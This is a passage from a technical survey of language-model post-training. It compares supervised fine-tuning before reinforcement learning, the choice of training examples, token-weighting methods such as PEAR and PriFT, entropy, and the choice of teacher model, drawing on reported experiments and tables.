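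Qian and colleagues found that their Qwen model used tools better when they skipped SFT before RL, perhaps because its earlier instruction tuning already let it handle the format.

RL can teach a model an output format without SFT if the format earns a reward. Cai and colleagues gave 0.1 points for using the right markers and 0.9 for a correct answer. Without SFT (a setting they call "cold-start RL"), the reward on Sudoku rose to 0.1 and stayed there. The model had learned the format but never reached a correct answer, so teaching it only the format beforehand would not have helped here.

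### Checking and backtracking

In early 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues proposed that RL works well on models that already have useful reasoning habits. According to a summary by Cai and colleagues, RL improved a Qwen model dramatically but a closely matched Llama model only slightly. Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on reasoning traces before RL. The fine-tuned model checked its work and backtracked more, and it improved more from RL than Llama had without fine-tuning.

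This result fits the idea that RL strengthens habits a model already has. But a supervised stage changes many things at once, including format, answer length and the chance of success. Cai and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of backtracking by using programs to write the training examples. For Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and for Sudoku, the programs searched for a solution and then added a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the right path. For Arc 1D, where the player infers the rule that changes one row of numbers into another, they tried hand-written rules in the same way. Cai and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the examples and applied RL.

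| Puzzle | Accuracy before training | After RL, examples without backtracking | Best number of backtracks | After RL, best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 90.8% | 0 | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 38.9% | 1 | 69.7% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 14.4% | 5 | 28.9% |

For comparison, QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 24.0% on Arc 1D, 51.5% on Countdown and 0.0% on Sudoku.

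Backtracking in the examples roughly doubled final accuracy on Sudoku and nearly doubled it on Countdown, but worsened results on Arc 1D. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking, but three puzzles are little evidence for such a rule, and these three differ in more than difficulty. Sudoku and Countdown require searching many combinations, whereas Arc 1D requires choosing the right rule from a small set. Even on Sudoku, more backtracking did not always help, since training broke down with ten backtracks as well as with one.

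Examples with almost no backtracking can also help the model. On eight kinds of puzzle, Cai and colleagues applied RL without SFT, fine-tuned the original model on the short solutions that the resulting models produced, and then ran RL again. The second round of RL beat the first on all the puzzles except Sudoku and Countdown. Solutions with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones on nearly every puzzle. However, the solutions came from models already trained with RL, which gave the second round a head start, and the improvement may owe more to that than to the style of the examples.

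Cai and colleagues found a similar result on Countdown with long traces from QwQ-32B, which they sorted into those with correct answers, wrong answers and no readable answer. RL reached about the same reward whichever group the model was primed on, and the models primed on wrong traces did only slightly better than a model with no SFT. So copying a strong model's style of reasoning did not add much here, although a model primed on the examples with one deliberate backtrack beat QwQ-32B.

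How often a model checks itself is also a poor guide to how well it reasons. *Reasoning Curriculum* used another language model to count four habits in the traces: setting subgoals, going through cases, verifying and backtracking. Almost all the traces included subgoals, whatever the training. The paper also compared models that went straight from a cold start to RL on many subjects with models that did a round of maths RL in between. In some subjects, both groups verified or backtracked about equally often, but the models with the extra round had higher average scores. This suggests that SFT can teach a model to imitate checking before the checks help much.

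### Few problems or unreliable rewards

The experiments so far used RL with correct rewards and, in most cases, plenty of problems. Rahman and colleagues tried training on only eight problems, training with wrong answer keys for some problems, and training with no answer key, where the reward was agreement with the model's own most common answer.

Qwen models learned mathematics well even from few problems or partly wrong answer keys. With eight training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving for about 300 steps before its training reward levelled off, and it gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a standard test of competition problems. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum reward after only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Qwen still trained well when up to 70% of the problems had wrong answer keys, whereas Llama's results got worse at 50%. Llama's training reward was nearly the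 same however many keys were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing answers.

The difference between Llama and Qwen lay in their reasoning. Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether each trace supported its final answer, and in mathematics many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not justify them. A lack of variety does not explain the difference, because Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's.

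They then tried to fix Llama before RL, starting from the base model Llama-3.2-3B. They gave some copies further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then ran SFT on every copy with the same 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Both kinds of example show the model how to present a solution, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the format.

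| Preparation before RL | Eight problems | Reward by majority vote | 70% wrong answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on final solutions | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| SFT on reasoning traces | modest gain | modest gain | no meaningful gain |
| Extra pre-training, SFT on final solutions | little or none | little or none | modest gain |
| Extra pre-training, SFT on reasoning traces | largest gain | largest gain | largest gain |

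Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model made no progress in any of the three settings. SFT on traces also raised the share of answers that the reasoning supported, and training took longer to level off.

Rahman and colleagues call SFT on reasoning traces necessary for learning under weak supervision. Their results mostly support this for Llama, except for the modest gain in the third row. The traces gave the model about one billion tokens of training, compared with 0.27 billion for the final solutions, so the comparison changed both the amount and the content of the training data. The need for traces also depended on the poor rewards, since the instruction-tuned Llama models generalized without additional SFT when they had correct answer keys and at least 512 problems.

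When 70% of the answer keys were wrong, SFT on traces did not help without the extra mathematical pre-training. This was a severe test because Rahman and colleagues used the model's own most frequent wrong answer as each wrong key. The reward therefore pushed the model toward mistakes it already tended to make, and a model that knew more mathematics was probably less likely to be misled.

### Stability, and ByteDance's reasons for SFT

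*Seed1.5-Thinking* (ByteDance, 2025) reports that RL on reasoning models "often crashes, especially for models without SFT", and that two runs can differ by as much as 10 points. But its reasons for using a supervised stage have more to do with users. It says that, compared with RL from a base model, its SFT model writes more readable answers, makes up fewer facts and produces less harmful content. DeepSeek had similar motives for making R1's traces readable.

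ByteDance used a longer supervised stage, with 400,000 examples. Experts first used prompts and conversations with an internal model to produce a few dozen good long reasoning traces. ByteDance trained a model on these, used it to generate many more and kept the correct ones. In the final set, 300,000 examples were problems with checkable answers, and the other 100,000 covered writing, general knowledge, safety and tool use. In early experiments, ByteDance found that too many examples without reasoning traces made the model explore much less, which agrees with the poor results Rahman and colleagues had with final solutions only.

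Better RL methods can provide some of the stability that developers want from SFT. ByteDance, for example, developed its RL methods to deal with the crashes and the differences between runs. It drops questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and gives unlikely tokens more room to become likely. When runs differ by 10 points, a small advantage for one recipe, measured once, could be luck.

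### Starting RL from a base model

R1-Zero had a very large base model, but much smaller models can also skip SFT. When Wang and colleagues applied RL directly to Qwen3-8B-Base using only mathematics problems, its score on AIME 2026 rose from 6.46% to 25.83%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 30.8% to 40.2%. In a separate run, direct RL on instruction-following raised its IF-Eval score from 46.0% to 86.2%. The same base model lost its formatting when Wang and colleagues tried direct RL with a search engine, so whether a model can skip SFT depends on the task as well as the model.

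The reward-signal calculation helps explain the success in mathematics. If a model solves a question 6.46% of the time, about two in three groups of 16 rollouts will contain both correct and incorrect answers, and so provide a useful signal. Many training problems are also easier than AIME.

The content of pre-training seems to matter more than the size of the model. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general base model, gained 32.1 points on MATH-500 from RL on eight problems. A model can't learn much mathematics from eight problems, so most of the gain must have come from better use of what it had learned in pre-training. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and its mathematical versions on another trillion tokens of mathematical text, while the Llama models in the study were trained on 9 trillion in total.

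The advantage is not inherent to Qwen. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pre-training data, Qwen behaved more like Llama: it did worse with fewer training problems, and its results suffered once half the answer keys were wrong. Llama behaved more like Qwen after extra mathematical pre-training and SFT on traces. Rahman and colleagues did not test the extra pre-training without SFT, so it is unclear whether the pre-training alone would have been enough for direct RL.

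A base model must also answer in a form the checker can read, which Llama's base models often fail to do. Rahman and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama for their main experiments because the base models did not reliably follow the required format, and *Reasoning Curriculum* made the same switch for the same reason. Published results for "RL without a cold start" on Llama therefore often start from a model that Meta had already put through supervised fine-tuning.

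Developers can check most of these conditions before they commit to a cold start. They can sample sixteen answers to each training problem, then count the problems that produce both successes and failures and the answers the checker can't read. If most answers are readable and a reasonable share of the problems give mixed results, RL can probably begin without SFT. If the checker can't read the answers but they are often correct, a few formatting examples may be enough. If the model almost never succeeds, it needs examples that show how to solve the problems, easier problems to start with, or feedback on individual steps.

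Even when direct RL works, a cold start may improve the final score. *Reasoning Curriculum* compared RL on many subjects with and without first fine-tuning the model on 10,000 maths examples from DeepSeek-R1. The cold start raised the average score over 16 tests from 55.06 to 57.68 for Qwen3-4B and from 41.94 to 46.99 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Almost half of Llama's improvement came from a single test of predicting a program's output, where its score rose from 23 to 61. On the other 15 tests, its average gain was just under 3 points, similar to Qwen's overall gain. Part of the gain may also be knowledge that the models learned from R1, which is much stronger, and would have kept without any RL.

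## Which supervised starting points does reinforcement learning improve most?

Developers who run SFT and RL as separate stages usually apply RL to the fine-tuned model with the best benchmark scores. This makes sense only if the best model after SFT is also the best after RL. Misra and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption, since their models differed widely in accuracy after SFT on corrupted examples but hardly at all after RL.

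Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested the assumption on a much larger scale. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million hours of processor time. They fine-tuned copies of Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Base and Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct on maths traces in many different ways, applied GRPO, and measured accuracy before and after on seven maths benchmarks. For each SFT method, they repeated the RL at least four times and reported the best result.

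### When the best model after SFT falls behind

For Llama, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Models that were more accurate after SFT tended to be more accurate after RL, but a developer who chose a starting model by its SFT accuracy alone would often choose wrongly.

Repetition is one reason that higher accuracy after SFT doesn't always lead to higher accuracy after RL. Mistral's accuracy after SFT kept rising over four passes through the same examples, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving after two. Eight passes took four times as much training as two and made the model better after SFT but worse after RL. On MATH-500, Llama models that saw varied examples without repetition scored 5 points lower after SFT than models that saw repeated ones, but 5.94 points higher after RL.

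For the same SFT compute, training twice on half the examples usually produces a better model than training once on all of them, both before and after RL.

Short examples caused a similar problem. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned some models on the shortest traces in a dataset and others on a random sample. The short traces raised accuracy faster during SFT, probably because they resembled what the models already wrote, but the models trained on them scored well below the others after RL. This matters in practice because many methods for selecting SFT data favour examples that are natural or easy for the model.

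With Qwen3-4B-Base, by contrast, every kind of SFT that Kang and colleagues tried made the model much more accurate before RL, but most kinds left it worse after RL than if they had skipped SFT. In one comparison, only two sets of examples improved the final result: the longest traces alone, and a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest. The mixture gave the best Qwen3 model in the study. Kang and colleagues limited examples and rollouts to about 8,000 tokens, a quarter of the limit DeepSeek used for R1's SFT, so they did not test very long traces.

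### Predicting the result of RL

An RL run in this study took up to five days, so a quick way to predict its outcome would save a lot of computation. Kang and colleagues found two measures that predicted the outcome better than accuracy did.

One measure is the loss on held-out examples, which are traces from the same dataset that the model did not see during SFT. After many passes over the training data, this loss can start to rise while benchmark accuracy keeps improving, because the model is fitting the particular wording of its training traces. Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from RL.

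The other measure is pass@k at a large k, here 64. Problems that the model solves only occasionally count almost fully toward pass@64, so it reflects the number of problems RL can learn from better than accuracy does.

The table shows how well each measure predicted the models' ranking after RL. A value of 1 means the predicted and actual rankings matched exactly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

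| What differed between the models | Base of the models | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

Held-out loss is not comparable across models trained on different kinds of examples, because some text is easier to predict. Pass@64 doesn't have this flaw, but it requires at least 64 answers to every test problem, which takes a lot of compute when the answers are long. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding models that have both low accuracy and high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

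The correlations are high, but each is based on only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. They also leave out Qwen3, whose finished models scored too similarly to rank, so the method is untested on the model family for which SFT helped least. Even so, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) later took up the general point, recommending that a model be judged by its potential for further training as well as by its current accuracy.

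### How much supervised training is enough?

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, looked for the best way to split a fixed set of problems between SFT and RL. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on traces from a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for increasing shares of the 7,500 MATH training problems, in steps of 10%, and used the remaining problems for RL. The RL stage rewarded correct answers and gave some extra reward for following the teacher's steps in the same order.

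The final score was highest when about 30% of the data (roughly 2,250 problems) went to SFT, and it fell gradually as that share grew. Li and colleagues suggest that too much SFT made the model copy its teacher and explore less. But every problem they added to SFT left one fewer for RL, so the decline could also come from having fewer RL problems. Separating the two effects would require using the same RL problems in every run.

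*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) avoids this difficulty by varying the number of passes through the SFT data instead. Its models learned to navigate between the screens of a simulated app. The model with one pass of SFT began RL with lower rewards than models with up to five, but it learned faster and reached the highest reward.

RL can fail after too little SFT as well as too much. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares RL on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes over the SFT data. RL worked after eight passes. It failed after one, when the model called its tools often but had not learned to use them well. It also failed after 16, even though SFT had made the model more accurate than it was after eight.

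The paper attributes the failure after 16 passes partly to a mismatch in token probabilities. RL usually uses one program to generate the rollouts and another to update the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch was about five times larger after 16 passes than after eight. Text returned by the tools also made the model more likely to produce very improbable tokens, which made the updates harder. A model can therefore become a bad starting point for reasons that don't show up in its accuracy or its reasoning.

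*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which short SFT leaves out useful skills and long SFT makes the model harder to change. But long SFT doesn't always have this effect. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used SFT to teach a model separate skills and RL to teach it to combine them. The researchers started RL from models saved after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 steps of SFT. Results after RL were much better with 2,000 steps than with 1,000, although accuracy before RL was only moderately higher. They peaked at about 3,000 steps and stayed high at 4,000, when the model fitted its SFT examples very closely.

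The results probably differ because this model needed SFT to learn skills that RL could not supply. If a model already has the skills, as Qwen3-4B probably did in mathematics, more SFT adds less and can still make the model less flexible. The best amount of SFT therefore depends on the model and the task, and the 30% from Li and colleagues' experiment is not a general rule.

### Changing which tokens the model learns from

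Developers can also keep the same examples and change how strongly the model learns from each token. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared existing methods of this kind on logic puzzles. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a method that ignores tokens to which the model assigns low probability gave the highest accuracy after SFT but the lowest after RL, below even ordinary SFT.

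Pass@k at a large k did not always rank these methods correctly either. Kang and colleagues varied the examples and the number of training passes but always used the ordinary SFT loss, so their predictor may be less reliable when the loss changes.

Zhang and colleagues' method, PEAR, is motivated by a mismatch between the text the teacher writes and the text the student would write. Suppose a trace contains steps A, B and then C. After A, the teacher gives B a probability of 0.9 and then C a probability of 0.8, but the student gives them only 0.1 and 0.2. Ordinary SFT still teaches the student to write A. In RL, the student will then write A but usually continue in a way that the trace did not prepare it for.

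PEAR therefore gives A a smaller weight in the loss. The weight of the token at position t is

Gₜ = γ^(T − t) × Δₜ₊₁ × Δₜ₊₂ × … × Δ_T

where T is the last position in the trace and Δⱼ is the student's probability for token j divided by the teacher's. The factor γ is slightly below 1, at 0.999, and reduces the influence of very long continuations. Leaving γ aside, the weight of A in the example is (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.8), or about 0.03. The student learns A at nearly full strength only if it could plausibly have written what comes next.

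In a trace with thousands of tokens, such a product can become extremely large or small, so Zhang and colleagues keep each ratio between about 0.92 and 1.35 before multiplying. With these limits, B and C would lower the weight of A only to about 0.85, but fifty unlikely tokens in a row would lower it to about 0.02.

The PEAR paper tests its method by fine-tuning models on about 100,000 correct puzzle solutions from Qwen3-8B and then applying the same RL to each model. The RL uses a different collection of puzzles, and the table gives accuracy on that collection.

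| Model | RL only | Ordinary SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

In mathematics, PEAR raised average accuracy after RL by 4 to 6 points for three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues report in detail. It raised the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, from 14% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the greater mismatch between that model and Qwen3-8B's text. But ordinary SFT left the model at 1% on AIME 2024, so it may have damaged reasoning that the model had learned from R1, and much of PEAR's advantage there could come from doing less of this damage.

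When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token only by its own ratio, maths accuracy after RL was lower than with ordinary SFT for three of four Qwen3 models. PEAR, which also considers the continuation, beat ordinary SFT on all four. It needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies with closed models rarely provide, but another model's probabilities can be used instead. On the puzzles, those from Qwen3-32B worked about as well as the real teacher's.

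### Comparing PEAR with PriFT

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler weight that does not involve the teacher. In one version, a token's weight is the probability the model gave it before SFT began. An earlier method, DFT, uses the probability from the model as it changes during SFT, which creates a feedback loop. Training makes a heavily weighted token more likely, which increases its weight again, while unlikely tokens get less and less weight. PriFT avoids this loop by taking all its weights from a frozen copy of the original model.

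The other version of PriFT keeps a token if that token and all those no more likely than it have a combined probability of at least 0.5, and ignores it otherwise. The most likely token always passes this test, even when its probability is only 0.3. The version that uses probabilities directly as weights would give this token a weight of 0.3, although it may be part of a difficult step that the model needs to learn.

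Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 100,000 worked maths solutions and then applied the same RL to every version. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| SFT method | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 42.7% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| PriFT, by probability | 36.7% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 70.2% |
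| PriFT, kept tokens only | 39.2% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 67.6% |

DFT was 13 points more accurate than ordinary SFT before RL but 3 points less accurate afterwards. Its pass@16 before RL was also slightly higher, so neither measure would have predicted the reversal. But the model with the best accuracy before RL also had the best accuracy after it, so high accuracy after SFT was not a disadvantage in itself.

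The size of the gain during RL can also be misleading. The model trained with ordinary SFT gained the most, 19.5 points, partly because it started so low. Ordinary SFT had reduced its score below the base model's 29.9%. Wang and colleagues did not apply RL directly to the base model, so it is unclear whether any of these supervised stages was better than none.

PEAR and PriFT both reduce the influence of text that is unlike the student's own. PEAR's weights depend on whether the student could continue the trace, while PriFT's depend only on how well each token fits the original model. Zhang and colleagues got poor results with single-token weights, but they calculated those weights using probabilities from the teacher and from a student that kept changing, so the results may not apply to PriFT. Neither paper compares the two methods directly.

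The success of PEAR and PriFT also seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that short examples, which were close to the models' own writing, prepared the models badly for RL. The difference may be that selecting short examples removes long solutions altogether. PEAR and PriFT keep the long solutions and reduce the weight of the parts that fit the student least.

### Does higher entropy before RL help?

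Higher entropy before RL should help because GRPO needs rollouts that differ, especially on hard problems, where nearly all attempts fail. If SFT has made one opening overwhelmingly likely and that opening doesn't lead to a correct solution, more rollouts will mostly repeat the same failure. More varied rollouts are more likely to include a correct solution, which RL can then reinforce.

Several experiments fit this argument. In *OPD Before RL*, the students with lower entropy gained less from RL. *POPE* (2026) reports that SFT on correct solutions to hard problems caused entropy to collapse, and that after RL the model solved fewer hard problems than one trained with the paper's own method, which guides exploration with the opening of a known solution. *ASTER* (2026) compares several starting points for models that use tools, and the one that kept the highest entropy during RL also performed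 better at the end. However, its training examples contained more interaction with tools, which could have improved performance regardless of entropy.

Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, found a large difference in entropy but no lasting benefit. Shen trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams. One version began with on-policy distillation from a 72-billion-parameter model. The other two began with SFT on the same teacher's correct solutions, one with settings chosen for geometry and the other with settings that preserved performance on a different visual maths test. All three then went through RL with nearly the same settings.

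| Starting point | Entropy early in RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 0.10–0.16 | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| SFT, settings for geometry | 0.015–0.04 | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| SFT, settings for the other test | 0.015–0.04 | 72.4% | 73.5% |

Before RL, the distilled model had the highest pass@16, although only its lead over the geometry SFT model was statistically clear. After RL, the three models' pass@16 scores were within 1.1 points of one another, and Shen found no reliable difference. Ordinary accuracy was 53 to 54% for all three. The distilled model still had higher entropy late in training, but this extra variety did not lead to better results.

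This test is narrow because Shen used one model and one main set of problems, and didn't independently repeat the training. Other published methods reach similar accuracy with the same model on these problems, so there may have been little room for any starting point to do better. The training data also differed: the distilled model was trained on all 2,101 problems, but the SFT models were trained on only the 807 that the teacher had solved in four attempts. The result is good evidence that higher entropy doesn't guarantee a better finished model, but it doesn't rule out a benefit on harder problems.

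Entropy before RL can also fail to predict differences that appear later. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning agents, which are models that take actions and receive responses from a program. One trains the model to predict only the actions in its examples, and the other trains it to predict the responses too. In models with 4 billion parameters, both kinds began RL with similar rewards and entropy, but the models that had also learned the responses ended with higher rewards and entropy. Learning how the environment responds presumably made exploration more useful.

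Part of the difficulty is that entropy reflects variety in wording as well as in method. A model may give "First" and "Let's" similar probabilities as the opening word of its answer to the primes problem, which raises its entropy without giving it another way to solve the problem. Variety in method may be more useful for RL.

### Choosing a method and improving it

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) designed an experiment in which they knew what methods a model had learned before RL. They used arithmetic on the eleven numbers from 0 to 10, where results wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 10 gives 9. Each problem also renamed the numbers to make it harder for the model to rely on arithmetic from pre-training.

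Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the operations and the result and asked for the starting number. A model could work forward through the operations or backward from the end. Either method can in principle solve both kinds of problem, but forward is the natural direction for finding the result and backward for finding the starting number.

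Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solutions that worked only forward, only backward, or in a random mixture of the two. The problems had 2 to 5 operations, and all three kinds of model solved about 80% of new problems of this length. The researchers then trained the models with RL, either on problems of the same length or on longer ones. The table gives accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 operations.

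| Methods in the examples | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 operations | After RL on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model trained only on the forward method scored 10 points higher than the mixed model before RL and 37 points lower afterwards. The mixed model at first picked a method more or less at random, but within about 40 steps of RL it had learned to work forward when the result was unknown and backward when the starting number was unknown. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection.

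The slower process, strategy improvement, made a known method more reliable on longer problems. RL raised the backward-only model's accuracy from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems with an unknown starting number, but only when the RL problems were longer than those in SFT. With short problems, the mixed model still learned to choose between methods, but the single-method models got slightly worse.

RL never taught a model the method it lacked. After RL on longer problems, the forward-only model solved 99.3% of problems with an unknown result but only 11.0% of those with an unknown starting number, close to the 9% or so expected from guessing among eleven numbers. At its starting accuracy of 10.7%, about 60% of groups of eight rollouts would have contained at least one correct answer, so a shortage of rewards doesn't explain the failure. But if most of those answers were lucky guesses, rewarding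 them could not teach the model how to solve the problem. Pass@k would also have been a poor guide here, because sixteen random guesses include the right answer about 78% of the time.

Strategy selection may also explain why some habits become more common during RL. When 90% of the RL problems had an unknown result, the mixed model learned to work forward about 90% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that models such as R1-Zero could similarly come to backtrack more often because backtracking suits the problems they are trained on.

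The same dependence on the examples appeared when problems had several linked parts. RL taught the model to solve problems with three to five parts if SFT had included two-part problems, but it brought no improvement on linked problems if SFT had included only single ones. This conflicts with an earlier study that found RL could teach a model to combine skills it already had. All these results come from one small model and an artificial task with two clear methods. Ordinary mathematics has many more methods, and a base model has usually seen many of them in pre-training.

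### Several solutions to each problem

Developers can add solution methods by using several teachers or by writing several solutions to each problem. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of several solutions with EquivAug, which converts a solution into symbols and rewrites it with rules that preserve the answer. For example, it can replace 3 × (4 + 5) with 3 × 4 + 3 × 5. A program checks the new version, and a language model turns it back into prose.

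They compared these solutions with the original ones, with solutions reworded by GPT-4o-mini or a similar model, and with correct solutions sampled from the student itself. They fine-tuned three models on each kind and then applied GRPO. Besides GSM8K, they used FOLIO, a test in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. The original FOLIO examples contain labels but no reasoning. The table gives accuracy after RL.

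| Examples for SFT | GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K, Qwen 3B | GSM8K, Llama 8B | FOLIO, Qwen 1.5B | FOLIO, Qwen 3B | FOLIO, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.87 | 83.00 | 72.47 | 64.08 | 75.61 | 73.39 |
| Student's own correct answers | 74.37 | 80.66 | 71.87 | 64.97 | 68.97 | 74.28 |
| Reworded | 74.52 | 82.90 | 75.20 | 62.56 | 72.51 | 75.17 |
| Different steps (EquivAug) | 76.95 | 83.09 | 76.35 | 65.41 | 78.27 | 75.61 |

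Solutions with different steps gave the best result in all six columns. On GSM8K, the models trained on reworded solutions were more accurate than the EquivAug models before RL but less accurate afterwards. For Llama, the model trained on reworded solutions scored 72.2% after SFT, compared with 67.8% for the EquivAug model, but scored about one percentage point lower than the EquivAug model after RL.

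However, the margins are often tiny. On GSM8K, EquivAug leads the original solutions by less than a tenth of a point for each of the two Qwen models, or about one problem in a test of 1,319. In a separate experiment that Liu and colleagues ran with what appears to be the same setup for the smallest model, EquivAug scores 75.06% instead of 76.95%. That 1.89-point difference is larger than EquivAug's lead over the next-best method in five of the six columns.

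Liu and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning steps varied between a model's answers after SFT. Models with more variety tended to be more accurate after RL, with rank correlations of 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.67 on FOLIO, but each comparison involved only four kinds of example. There are clear exceptions. On FOLIO, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bare labels had almost no variety but did better after RL than the models trained on reworded solutions or on the student's own. The smallest model got its highest variety score by switching between very short answers and long restatements of the question, rather than between different methods.

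In the separate experiment on GSM8K, Liu and colleagues allowed up to 3, 5, 10 or 20 solutions per problem. Both variety and accuracy after RL were highest with a limit of five. Accuracy fell from 75.06% at that limit to 73.09% with a limit of 20. Rewriting a solution repeatedly also lowered accuracy, probably because the steps became unnatural.

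## Which teacher model should write the examples?

When researchers train the same student on examples from several teachers, the strongest teacher often doesn't produce the best student. This happens even though the strongest teacher solves more problems, so more of its answers survive rejection sampling, and its reasoning ought to be better.

### QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1

In the first half of 2025, many open reasoning datasets used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested that choice as part of more than 1,000 experiments on building a dataset. They divided the work into six steps: finding sources of questions, mixing the sources, filtering the questions, removing duplicates and sampling several answers to each question, filtering the answers, and choosing the teacher. They varied one step at a time. For each option they produced 31,600 examples,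 fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training questions | Teacher | All eight tests | Maths tests | Code tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 58.7 | 29.5 | 44.6 |
| Code | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 54.7 | 27.2 | 46.5 |
| Code | Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 29.0 | 52.1 | 0.5 | 37.2 |
| Maths | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 71.6 | 10.9 | 53.2 |
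| Maths | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 |
| Maths | Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 30.6 | 49.0 | 7.1 | 38.2 |

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 is the stronger model. Students trained on QwQ-32B's answers averaged 1.9 points higher than R1's students when the training questions were about code, and 2.6 points higher when they were about maths. R1 itself beats QwQ-32B by 9 points on CodeElo, a programming test, by 8 on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. When the training questions were about maths, QwQ-32B's student led by 6.8 points on the maths tests but trailed by 4 on the code tests.

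If anything, the comparison favoured R1, because Guha and colleagues had used R1's answers when choosing the questions and filters in the earlier steps. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, was a poor teacher for both subjects. The student trained on its code answers scored 0.5% on code tests, which probably reflects a problem with the form of the answers as well as their quality.

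Guha and colleagues found that none of the ways they tried to filter the teacher's answers clearly improved results in any subject, so they left that step out. In maths, the student averaged 40.0 when trained on answers that a GPT model had judged correct, compared with 41.6 when trained on a random selection of the same size. If wrong answers do so little harm, a teacher that makes fewer mistakes has less of an advantage.

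### The same questions, answered correctly by three teachers

Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, gave the same questions to three teachers: DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and AM-Thinking-v1, a 32-billion-parameter model. Each teacher tried each question until it produced an answer that passed a check. The passing answers formed three parallel sets of 1.89 million examples, and Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set.

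| Test | AM-Thinking-v1 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.2 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| MATH-500 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 95.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 59.6 | 57.0 |

The smallest teacher produced the best student on all four tests. DeepSeek had earlier distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-32B with 800,000 examples, and that model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Using more than twice as many examples from R1 did not improve on that score, though the two projects also used different questions and settings. Changing the teacher added 13 points.

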